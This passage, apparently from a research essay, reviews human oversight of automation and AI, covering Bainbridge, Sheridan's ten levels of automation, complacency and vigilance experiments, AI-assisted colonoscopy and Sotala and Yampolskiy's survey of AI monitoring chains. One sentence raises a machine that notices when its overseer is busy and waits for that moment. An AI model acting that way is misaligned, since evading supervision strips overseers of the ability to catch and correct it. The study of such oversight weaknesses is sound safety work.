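In their 2015 survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy made a closely related argument about Oracle AI, which would only answer questions. They warned in section 5.1.2 that people might lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to verify an oracle's advice, even if they officially remained in the loop. Time and intelligence correspond to Bainbridge's two obstacles. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cited a warning that an oracle might choose a plan no human could understand. This would be an extreme form of Bainbridge's impossible task, because the person couldn't even tell what they were being asked to accept or reject.

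Sotala and Yampolskiy's main example was APACHE, a program that gives doctors medical advice. They cited Friedman and Kahn's suggestion that as the medical profession came to trust the program, doctors might begin to act on its recommendations automatically and find it increasingly difficult to challenge them. Sotala and Yampolskiy added that officials can avoid blame for mistakes by following established procedures to the letter, and that following an AGI's recommendations would protect them even better, so people stop checking partly to protect their careers.

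Bainbridge had much less to say about authority and blame, and some of her examples show people resisting automation rather than deferring to it. The operators on the night shift wanted to switch to manual. She also quoted a 1972 observation that people were willing to let a computer take most of the responsibility when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. So a person who can't properly judge a machine may reject its good decisions as well as accept its bad ones, and an AI-risk writer who considers only excessive trust will miss the first problem.

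Sotala and Yampolskiy also reviewed ways to help a weaker judge. One was to mix in test questions with known answers. Another was a chain of AI systems in which each monitors a slightly more capable one and people check the weakest. They doubted the chain would work, since it could break at any point and needed a trustworthy system at the bottom. Bainbridge had raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale when she asked who would notice if the alarm system failed.

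Bainbridge's paper passes the first two tests for anticipation of claim 2. She described the same causes, including speed, inattention, lost skill, missing information and a supervisor whose judgment is worse than the machine's. She also concluded that a human check can't always be the safeguard, and a reader in 1983 could have seen this without knowing anything about AI risk. For the fastest failures, she wanted the safeguard to be in the machine, much as Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that even an AGI that only gives advice needs a safe design. If no safe design was available, she would not have built the process, but they considered giving up AGI unworkable because they knew of no similar general-purpose technology that people had abandoned for good. No single company or government can decide against AGI for everyone, the way a power company can decide against a reactor.

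Bainbridge was writing about machines that follow fixed rules, and her argument begins with decisions that people can fully specify. An engineer who couldn't check such a computer while it was running could still compare its records with its specification later. A modern AI system that has learned from data may have no written rule to compare its records with, which is the problem in claim 3. The machines Bainbridge had in mind also didn't try to mislead anyone. Her advice to let the operator trace the computer's decisions works only if the record shows how the computer actually reached them.

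Bainbridge's argument has become more relevant with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) applied her irony to these systems. They argued that agents produce more than people can meaningfully review, and that users who must approve one step after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. They wrote that "oversight degrades the overseer" because using agents also weakens the skills needed to supervise them. They described some of the evidence as early.

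Mitchell and colleagues also pointed out that developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback, so if tired or unskilled users approve bad work, their approval could become part of the training and make the next version worse. This danger did not exist in the plants Bainbridge described in 1983, where an inattentive operator might have missed a fault but the controller would not have learned from the mistake.

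## Sheridan on how decisions pass from people to machines

The operator Bainbridge describes has to check a computer that somebody else has already put in charge. Sheridan spent much of his career on the earlier choice of how much of a task to give the computer. He first encountered this choice with machines that were too far away for anyone to steer well.

### Supervising at a distance

A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, so a person on Earth controlling a mechanical arm there would see each movement late. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a delay between an operator's controls and a mechanical arm. Most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, making a short movement and then stopping to see what had happened. This was effective but slow. With the moon's delay, waiting would add about 100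 seconds to a job with 40 separate movements.

Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed putting a computer at the remote site to make limited decisions. The operator might tell it to pick up a rock, and it would steer the arm itself, so the operator would wait once for each instruction instead of once for each movement. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, a person sets goals for a computer that does the controlling, then watches and steps in if needed. Sheridan recalled in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that it also had advantages when there was no delay, because an arm that is about to hit or drop something may have to react faster than a distant operator can. AI researchers could have learned of this work early, because Sheridan and Ferrell presented *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators* (1969) at the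 first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

The supervisor has five tasks: planning the job, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring it while it works, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the experience. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), an essay from around the end of the 1980s that an Italian journal reprinted, compares this role to that of a manager with a human subordinate. Bainbridge was mostly concerned with monitoring and intervening. Planning and teaching come before the machine starts, and someone who does only those still decides what the machine is for.

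Sheridan suspected that people might lose some of this work too. He wrote that AI researchers were already encroaching on planning, and that the last human task might be deciding what is good. He knew of nobody who claimed a computer could do that. But he also thought it difficult or impossible to get supervisors to state their goals and criteria exactly.

### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank set out a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Each level divides the same decision differently between a person and a computer. The table paraphrases the version of the scale that later became standard and applies it to an invented case in which a bank must decide how to handle a suspicious card payment.

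| Level | Who does what | The suspicious payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | An employee searches the account and decides |
| 2 | The computer lists the options | The program lists blocking the card, phoning the customer and doing nothing |
| 3 | The computer cuts the list to a few | It drops the phone call because it is 3 a.m. |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option | It recommends blocking the card |
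| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | It blocks the card when the employee clicks "yes" |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person objects in time | It blocks the card after a minute unless the employee clicks "no" |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always tells the person | It blocks the card and notifies the employee |
| 8 | The computer acts and tells the person if asked | The employee can look up the block |
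| 9 | The computer acts and decides whether to tell the person | It reports only the blocks it rates as important |
| 10 | The computer acts and ignores the person | The employee has no part in it |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of doing nothing. Suppose the program flags 600 payments an hour and the employee can look at 60. At level 5, the other 540 wait for an answer, customers complain, and the bank can see that it is short of staff. At level 6, the program blocks all 540 cards without anyone examining them. The queue disappears, and the bank's records show that an employee had the chance to object to each block.

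The higher levels restrict what the employee finds out. At level 8, the employee has to know what to ask about. At level 9, the program chooses what to report, and if it wrongly rates a whole class of blocks as unimportant, the employee may never hear of them.

Even at level 10, people haven't necessarily lost control. A car's airbag inflates without input from the driver, but the manufacturer can recall the car and change the design. The scale describes who makes a decision, not whether people can later take back the authority to make it.

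Sheridan (2014) addressed one part of this omission, the question of who sets the level. *Automation as alien*, an article for pilots and air traffic controllers, distinguished "adaptable" automation, which a person adjusts, from "adaptive" automation, which changes its own behavior according to measurements such as speed or traffic. An adaptive system could take over from an overloaded operator, but somebody would first have to find a quick and reliable way to measure workload, and then decide how long the machine should wait before taking control.

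Authority can also return to people without their noticing. Sheridan's example was the crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. To descend faster, the pilot selected an autopilot mode that instead started a climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode that doesn't control airspeed. Neither the pilot nor the two others watching noticed that the crew was now responsible for airspeed. The aircraft slowed, sank and struck a seawall.

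A single number also leaves out much about a system that does several kinds of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. An employee at the bank might be completely free to decide on the payments on the screen, but see only those that a program has selected from millions. Automation is then low in the choosing stage and very high in the two stages before it, and the employee never sees a fraud that the program misses.

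Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each arrangement first by its effects on people and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision, an unusual order for engineers. The four effects they named were mental workload, awareness of the situation, loss of skill, and complacency, meaning that people check a machine less because it has usually been right. Experimenters have since measured several of these effects.

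### Whether the levels mislead designers

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed studies of levels of autonomy and found them of little help to designers. In its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the board objected that the levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. It also objected that they imply a vehicle can stay at one level for an entire mission, when in practice different functions may need different levels at different times.

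A single scale can also give the false impression that a person must lose any control the computer gains. Anti-lock brakes are a counterexample because they release and reapply the brakes much faster than a driver could, which lets the driver steer better.

Other critics doubt the predictions that researchers have based on the levels. In a response to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models based on how people process information may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. What happens in real workplaces often differs from what the models predict. Jamieson and Skraaning wanted researchers to spend less time on constrained, artificial tasks and more on the problems of people who design real control rooms.

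Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, also replied to Kaber, arguing in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018) that the level of automation is still one of the main things a designer has to choose. The 2000 model is also less naive than some critics imply. Its division into stages allows a system to have several levels at once. Parasuraman and colleagues also wrote that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it, which is close to Hollnagel and Dekker's complaint about the substitution principle. In 2014 Sheridan used the levels to point out that whether to keep pilots "in the loop" isn't a yes-or-no choice.

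The critics have a strong case against using a level to predict how well people will perform. But the levels remain useful for describing who had the authority to make a decision, which is their main use in the loss-of-control argument.

### What pushes a decision up the scale

Sheridan gave several reasons for handing a decision to a machine. The person may be too far away, or too slow to stop a mechanical arm from dropping something. Another reason is economy. In his account of how remote control developed, the last stage is one person supervising several machines, and that person can't approve every movement each machine makes.

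By 2014 Sheridan also wrote that the "computer community" always wanted to make automation smarter, and that air traffic controllers were under pressure to give up continuous monitoring. A computer would watch for possible collisions and call the controller when one seemed likely, leaving the controller free to coordinate flight plans and traffic. He asked whether the controller would then have time to drop the other task, understand the situation, decide, and contact the aircraft.

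These reasons might lead a sensible engineer or manager to move one system up one or two levels. In section 5.1.1 of their 2015 survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy added competition, a reason that Sheridan did not develop, to explain why the owners of an Oracle AI would be tempted to let it act as well as answer. High-frequency trading programs decide within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade, and even slower investors gain from being quicker than their rivals.

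Sotala and Yampolskiy cited Wallach and Allen's observation that the US military hoped to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop" to "on the loop". An operator in the loop has to give the order before the weapon may fire, which is level 5 on Sheridan's scale. An operator on the loop watches and intervenes if something goes wrong, which is level 6 if there is time to object beforehand and level 7 if there isn't. Some missile-defense systems already gave people only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that a military may have little choice but to hand over more control if its opponent's systems are becoming more autonomous.

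Competition can force an organization to choose a higher level of automation than it would like. Two trading companies might both prefer to have employees approve large trades, and each could afford to if the other did the same. Once one drops the approval step, the other has to follow or lose money, even if its managers still think the step was wise. Sheridan proposed educating operators, giving workers a say in whether and how to introduce the machines, and setting clear rules on authority and responsibility. These remedies can help an organization that is free to choose its level of automation, but the two companies would need a rule that binds them both.

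Sheridan anticipated only part of claim 1, that people hand decisions to machines because the machines do better. He described the same causes in particular machines and workplaces, and noticed that automation "creeps" into aircraft and air traffic control. But he did not conclude that a series of reasonable steps could lead to an outcome people had not chosen. In 2014 he took the research to imply that some level between full automation and full human control is best. In *Automation*, an undated essay, he wrote that automation has not replaced people "and never will".

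The dispute over Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, is partly about which decisions people had authority over. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, November 2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but it does not show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people may have worked at once. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (*Outlook India*, September 2026).

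Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. *The Next Web* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. If a person did approve each target, Maven was no higher than level 5 at the stage of choosing an action. That approval would not show how much the person relied on the earlier stages. Old information about a building could mislead whoever approved the strike, whether it came from a program or a human analyst, and finding out which had supplied it would require the records of that strike.

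*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central system at OpenAI that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system is designed for the supervisor's fourth task, intervening. If somebody needs ten minutes to notice a problem and five more to decide that it is serious before giving the order, the model keeps working for more than fifteen minutes, and the speed of the halt makes little difference. An automatic monitor could give the order sooner, but the decision to intervene would then have moved up the scale, from a person to a machine.

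Sheridan warned that switching off automation in aviation only seems like an easy solution, because people need time to work out what has gone wrong and recover control, sometimes much longer than designers expect. OpenAI's problem is easier because no one has to take control of a training job after it is halted. OpenAI's system also lets people take back decisions they have handed over, which Sheridan's ten levels of automation don't cover.

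### Alienation and abandoned responsibility

Sheridan published his best-known warning about the effects of computers on people, *Computer Control and Human Alienation*, in MIT's *Technology Review* in 1980. In 2014 he summarized the article as a list of ways automation had alienated its users. They often don't understand how it works or why it does what it does, and don't quite trust it. But they also sometimes trust it too much, crediting it with more knowledge than it has, which can get them into trouble when conditions are unusual.

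A few years after the article appeared, Boise State University business researchers Minch and Ray (1986) reported four points from it in *Alienation and Computer User Attitudes*: computers make people dependent on them, seem magical and hard to understand, make operators remote from their jobs, and lead society to stop seeing hard work as the route to success. They matched these points to types of alienation from sociology, such as powerlessness, and wrote a questionnaire that they gave to 257 students. In one item, they asked whether the students felt that they controlled computers or that computers controlled them.

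Minch and Ray's reading of Sheridan is useful because later concerns about AI risk could not have influenced it. They treated alienation as a possible explanation for frustrated users and failed information systems, and as nearly the opposite of user satisfaction. They are only two readers, but nothing in their account suggests that they read Sheridan as warning that people might become unable to correct or stop the machines.

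In the essay from around 1990, Sheridan listed six forms of alienation. Operators lose physical contact with the product. Their work changes, and they may lose their skills and sense of identity as a result. They may not understand what the machine will do next, may feel dependent on it and inferior to it, and may begin to feel enslaved by it. They may also abandon responsibility for what it does.

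Abandoned responsibility bears most directly on loss of control. An operator who feels inferior to a machine may still check it carefully, but one who no longer feels responsible has little reason to. The system would still formally be at level 5, with a person approving every action, but it would work much like level 7. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe officials in a similar position, who follow an AGI's recommendations to avoid blame.

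Sheridan counted dependence as a form of alienation, but in *Automation* he also listed it as a component of trust in a machine, along with reliability, familiarity and understandability. People may therefore keep trusting a machine partly because they can no longer do without it, in which case their trust is poor evidence that the machine is trustworthy.

In 2014 Sheridan took up the practical question of who should answer for mistakes. When hardware fails, he wrote, the failure is usually detectable, and one can blame the machine or the people who designed or maintained it. More often the situation is "murky" because the weather is unusual, the software wasn't designed for exactly what happened, or somebody slightly misunderstood what information the automation had or what it was doing.

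Sheridan wrote about society as well as operators. According to Martin and colleagues in 1991, he and his co-authors asked how to adapt automation to "man, culture and society" in a 1983 lecture to a congress of control engineers, and approached the question with a scale of how much assistance a computer might give. The last main chapter of Sheridan's 1992 book on telerobotics is about social implications. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Social Implications*, a set of slides for a 2004 course that cites the book, lists problems such as over-trusting technology, smart weapons, government at a distance, and groups in which nobody is accountable.

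The slides also quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1979 that technology develops too fast to leave time for self-correction, and that the freedom to make corrections becomes "more and more restricted". This comes very close to the fear that a whole society could lose control. But the idea is Jonas's, he was writing about technology in general, and the lecturer chose to include it in the slides. In his own essays, Sheridan wrote about centralized management, lost skills and workers who feel enslaved, and he assumed that the choice was still open. He ended the essay from around 1990 by saying that society must decide what mix of human and machine is best.

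Sheridan described how control engineers had also divided the subject between two committees of their international federation. One modeled the human operator mathematically, and the other studied the social effects of automation and spoke up for workers. Members agreed that both views were essential but found them very hard to combine. Sheridan's own work has a similar gap, with little to connect the levels, which describe who decides, to the lists of alienation, which describe how people feel about it.

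In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover, as AI systems slowly replace them in each. Institutions serve people fairly well partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work and supply most of the revenue, institutions will need people less and be under less pressure to treat them well. Changes in one area can speed up changes in another, for example when companies that have replaced their staff spend the profits on lobbying for looser rules. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could be irreversible.

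Sheridan worried that people would come to depend on machines. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will no longer need people, a change that Sheridan's ten levels don't measure. A country might keep every important decision at level 5, with a conscientious official approving each one, while its government needed fewer and fewer of its citizens. The argument is theoretical, and it depends on AI being able to replace people in nearly all their work. If people remain better or cheaper at a large share of that work, institutions will still have a practical reason to keep them content.

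## What experiments show about people who supervise automation

Requiring an official to approve every decision is a safeguard only if the official notices the bad ones. Since the Second World War, psychologists have measured how well people do this kind of monitoring, first with radar screens, then with cockpit instruments, and recently with medical AI. Most of the experiments test parts of claim 2, that overseers can't check a machine or step in soon enough. A few also bear on claim 1, because they measured how much better people performed with the machine's help.

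### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test, which Noyes describes in a short history of the subject, military personnel watched a clock-like device that moved in single steps and looked for an occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review for designers of military vehicles, reports that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention came from this research. Later experiments have repeatedly found the same decline, and at least half of it usually happens in the first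 15 minutes.

Watchers may miss more signals as a session goes on because they become more reluctant to report them, rather than because their eyesight or alertness declines. Researchers can investigate this by counting false alarms as well as misses. If people have become worse at telling a double step from a single one, both errors will rise. If they have only become more reluctant to report a signal, misses will rise but false alarms will fall. Many experiments show the second pattern, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare the signals are. Such caution is reasonable if a false alarm is as harmful as a miss, but not if a miss lets a submarine through. People do become less able to see the difference when the task is very demanding, for example when the signals are faint or arrive quickly.

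Mackworth found that shorter work periods, breaks and feedback all improved performance. Other researchers found that people who had practiced with frequent signals did better afterwards, even when the signals became rare. The findings on complicated displays conflict. In one experiment, people who monitored three displays at once got worse almost immediately. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. The performance of a control-room operator with dozens of instruments may therefore not decline the way it did in the clock test.

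Mackworth's subjects also had no machine to rely on, whereas an operator who knows that a computer is monitoring the same dial has an additional reason to look away.

### Steady machines and busy people

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied what happens when people share monitoring with a computer, using two experiments with 40 people in total on a simple flight simulator. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), describes the main experiment in detail. In that experiment, each of 24 adults used a joystick to keep a target centered and pumped fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges. The gauges went wrong 16 times every ten minutes. The computer corrected most of the faults, and the person had ten seconds to catch any it missed.

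For some people, the computer caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute period, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For others, it alternated between these two rates. People whose computer alternated were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with a constant rate caught far fewer. When the researchers turned off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the constant-rate group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

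It made no significant difference whether the steady computer missed two of the 16 faults or seven. People should not trust a computer that misses seven, so its consistency seems to have mattered more than its quality. This complicates the idea, from vigilance research, that planting extra faults would keep supervisors alert, because a higher miss rate did not help here when it stayed constant.

The instructions may have made people neglect the gauges more. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also to supervise the automation and catch whatever it missed. People who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. Both groups received the same instructions, so these can't explain the difference between the groups. In the second experiment, when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected faults very efficiently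 however reliable the computer was.

The supervisor's other work therefore matters a great deal. A company that installs a reliable machine will usually want its operator to do other work too, since paying someone only to watch would waste much of the saving. This creates the conditions in which people missed the most faults. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that the same could happen with machines more than 99% reliable, although they did not test any.

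They also looked for early signs of lost skill. In a companion experiment, another group of 24 people did a task by hand for ten minutes, left it to the computer for ten, and took it back, repeating the cycle four times. Their performance showed no lasting decline. This is mildly encouraging for Bainbridge's proposal that operators should run the plant by hand for part of each shift, but an experiment with such short periods of automation can reveal little about how skills change over a decade.

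### Following a machine that is wrong

A person supervising an automated adviser can miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or follow the machine's bad advice when better information is available. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied both mistakes with Kathleen Mosier and others in the 1990s. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on another flight simulator.

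Half of the students had an automated aid that told them when to respond to a gauge or a point on a map. The other half had only the instruments. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Skitka warned the students that the aid could make mistakes and told them the instruments were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
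|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed every one, even though the correct information was on the same screen. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who followed more of the wrong instructions were more likely to agree that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility", which resembles the abandoned responsibility that Sheridan described. But they answered that question after the experiment, and some may have been looking for an excuse.

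The students with the aid still did better overall, which is direct evidence for the first step in claim 1. The aid saved each student about 11 mistakes on the 88 events it handled correctly and caused about six on the other 12. An organization that counts total mistakes would therefore buy the aid. But if a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about twice as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the organization would have been better off without it. Managers may find that hard to judge in advance, because ordinary mistakes appear in the records every week and the more harmful ones may not have happened yet.

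Skitka then tried several remedies with 144 students, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. Three made no significant difference to either kind of mistake: adding a second person, displaying the word "Verify" with each of the aid's instructions, and telling students beforehand that they had to check the instructions. Students who learned specifically about the two kinds of mistake followed fewer wrong instructions, on average 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid had failed to report.

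The failure of the second person matters for AI oversight because requiring two people to approve a decision is a common safeguard. If each person independently missed 40% of problems, a pair would miss only 16%. But people who rely on the same aid are not independent, and may both miss what it misses. In Skitka's pairs, the second student also had multiplication problems to do. A reviewer with no other duties and no access to the aid might have been more useful, but Skitka did not test this.

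Skitka's participants were students with little at stake, so her results are limited evidence about professionals. She reported that a related simulator study with pilots in two-person crews had found the same problem. In a later study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more likely than others to miss events that the automation had not announced. One possible reason is that experienced pilots, though they may know the instruments better, have also spent more years seeing the automation work.

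### What happens after a failure

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) provided a larger body of evidence by combining 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning, the critics of the levels of automation, discussed it in their reply to Kaber. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Onnasch and colleagues counted a system as more automated if it did more of a task, or if it helped choose or carry out an action rather than only supplying information.

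For each experiment, they ranked the systems from least to most automated and compared this order with the ranking of the results. A score of 1 means the two orders agree perfectly, and −1 means they are exactly reversed.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
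| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved results in routine operation and worsened them after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues called this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree has farther to fall. They found no level of automation that brought the benefits without the drawbacks, and they doubted the common advice that a medium level is best. The right level depends on how often a particular machine fails and how much damage a failure does.

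They also reported that the damage was greatest when automation moved from analyzing information to choosing an action. Six experiments involved this shift, but only two of them, both from the same research group, measured performance after a breakdown. The average score after a breakdown was −0.90. If the finding holds, it suggests that an AI adviser should show people the evidence and leave the choice to them. The idea is plausible, since people who choose for themselves have to keep track of what is going on, but it needs more evidence.

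The scores are based on rankings, so they measure how consistently automation helped or hurt, not by how much. A small but statistically significant difference counts as much as a large one. Most of the participants were students. None of the experiments exposed them to automation failures during training, although doing so had reduced such problems elsewhere. The results therefore describe what happens when a breakdown takes people by surprise, a situation that airlines and nuclear plants spend money to prevent.

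### Doctors who work with AI

Skill loss is harder to study than inattention because it takes longer, but colonoscopy offers an unusually good opportunity. Doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. In recent years, some have used AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals already record how often each doctor finds growths, so researchers can compare how well doctors did without AI before they got used to it and how well they do without it afterward.

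*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centers. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

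The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The Hospitalist reported that once AI arrived, the centers randomly decided which patients would have it, but that does not make the patients from before and after comparable. The two groups may have differed in health, or the season or workload may have had an effect. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who was not involved in the study, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The fall was larger in centers that had started with higher detection rates. This surprised the researchers, but it would be expected if those centers had had an unusually good three months beforehand.

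A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The researchers counted polyps of at least five millimeters, a broader category than adenomas.

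| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After it was removed, they performed about as well as they had at the start, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. These doctors seem neither to have learned from the AI nor to have lost skill by using it, although Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last. AI had no significant effect on the experienced doctors in any phase.

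Every doctor in the Norwegian trial went through the phases in the same order, so other changes over time could have hidden a loss. Phases were often many months apart, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The two studies also conflict less than they appear to. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, with a confidence interval from 11% to 47%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the interval runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A fall of 15 or 20% would fit both. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on some patients, and they may have looked less carefully on days without it even though they were still able to look carefully. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for a year and others to work without it, then compare both groups without AI.

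There is better evidence that AI can mislead doctors who use it. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions from a decision-support system made radiologists at every level of experience significantly less accurate at reading mammograms. The less experienced were more likely to follow the suggestions. Like Skitka's students, the radiologists had plenty of relevant information, since the image was in front of them.

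### Whether clearer displays help

If people check too little because they can't see what a machine is doing, one remedy is to show them. This matters to American nuclear plants, whose owners want more automation to reduce running costs. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory have been developing a computer system that would diagnose faults and recommend actions, but leave operators to carry them out. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the laboratory, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) asked how much such operators need to know about how the automation works.

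They pointed out that engineers use "transparency" in two opposite senses. It can mean that people can see what the machine is doing, or that they see through it like a clean window and forget it is there. The 737 MAX software was transparent in the second sense, and correspondence between its developers and the regulator indicates that this was deliberate. A rule that requires an AI system to be "transparent" without specifying the sense could therefore produce the opposite of what its drafters intended.

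The best-known design framework for transparency in the first sense comes from US military research and specifies what a computer should show its user about its plans, reasoning and predictions. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on it and found the results unconvincing. More information only sometimes improved performance, and the effects on mental workload were mostly weak. Some users understood the situation slightly better, but one experiment found no improvement. Experimenters had also interpreted the framework differently, so a failure might be due to a particular screen rather than the general idea.

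All of these experiments involved military decision aids, so they can't show whether the framework would help a nuclear operator. But they give reason to doubt that an explanation automatically improves supervision. An explanation is one more thing to read, and a busy supervisor may ignore it just as Skitka's students ignored the word "Verify".

### From pilots and operators to users of AI agents

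Someone who supervises several AI agents while doing more pressing work is in much the same position as the people in the complacency experiments, since the agents rarely make mistakes. There is little reason to expect people to stay more attentive when the machine writes code than when it watches gauges. The experiments therefore support Mitchell and colleagues' concern that people who approve one step after another will stop examining each one closely.

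Error rates could be higher among users of AI agents, for two reasons. First, mistakes are harder to find. In the experiments, people followed an automated aid even when a glance at a gauge was enough to show that it was wrong, whereas finding a mistake in an agent's report or program may take an hour and a good knowledge of the subject. Second, pilots and nuclear operators have to qualify for their jobs and practice emergencies in simulators, but anyone can start using an agent without training.

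On the other hand, agent users often have more time. The simulated gauge faults lasted ten seconds, but a programmer can leave an agent's changes overnight, test them, or ask a colleague to review them before anyone uses them. This advantage disappears if the agent has already sent an email, moved money or deleted a file, so the cockpit research is a better guide for actions like these.

The evidence on skill applies least well to AI. The simulator experiments lasted hours, and the two colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on a single visual skill. They don't show whether a programmer who has delegated most coding for five years could still recognize a badly designed program. AI systems also change faster than cockpit instruments. A new model may make different mistakes from the old one, so an experienced user can still look for the wrong ones.

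Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about using artificial tasks to predict what happens in real workplaces apply here as well. Even for partly automated cars, which far more people use than any flight simulator, Vasta and Biondi (2025) described the earlier findings as mixed in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*. Some studies found that supervising the car was about as demanding as driving it. The laboratory results are a good guide to the problems an organization should look for among the people who supervise its agents, but the organization would have to measure how often those problems occur. It could, for instance, plant known errors at irregular intervals and count how many the supervisors catch.

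None of this research suggests that human supervision is worthless. Skitka's students caught more than half of the events that their aid failed to report. But the faults in her experiment were scripted and didn't depend on where the students were looking. No one in these experiments had to supervise a machine that could tell when its overseer was busy and had a reason to wait for that moment.

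## Perrow on accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

In the simulator experiments, gauges went wrong one at a time, and whether the person caught one fault had no effect on the next. Perrow studied accidents in which several faults affect one another, so that even alert, experienced operators can't tell what is happening. He had written a paper on his central case, Three Mile Island, for the president's commission that investigated the accident.

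### Three Mile Island

The reactor had two loops of water. The first carried heat away from the nuclear fuel, under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. It passed the heat to the second loop, where the water turned to steam and drove a turbine. If the second loop stopped, it could no longer remove heat from the first.

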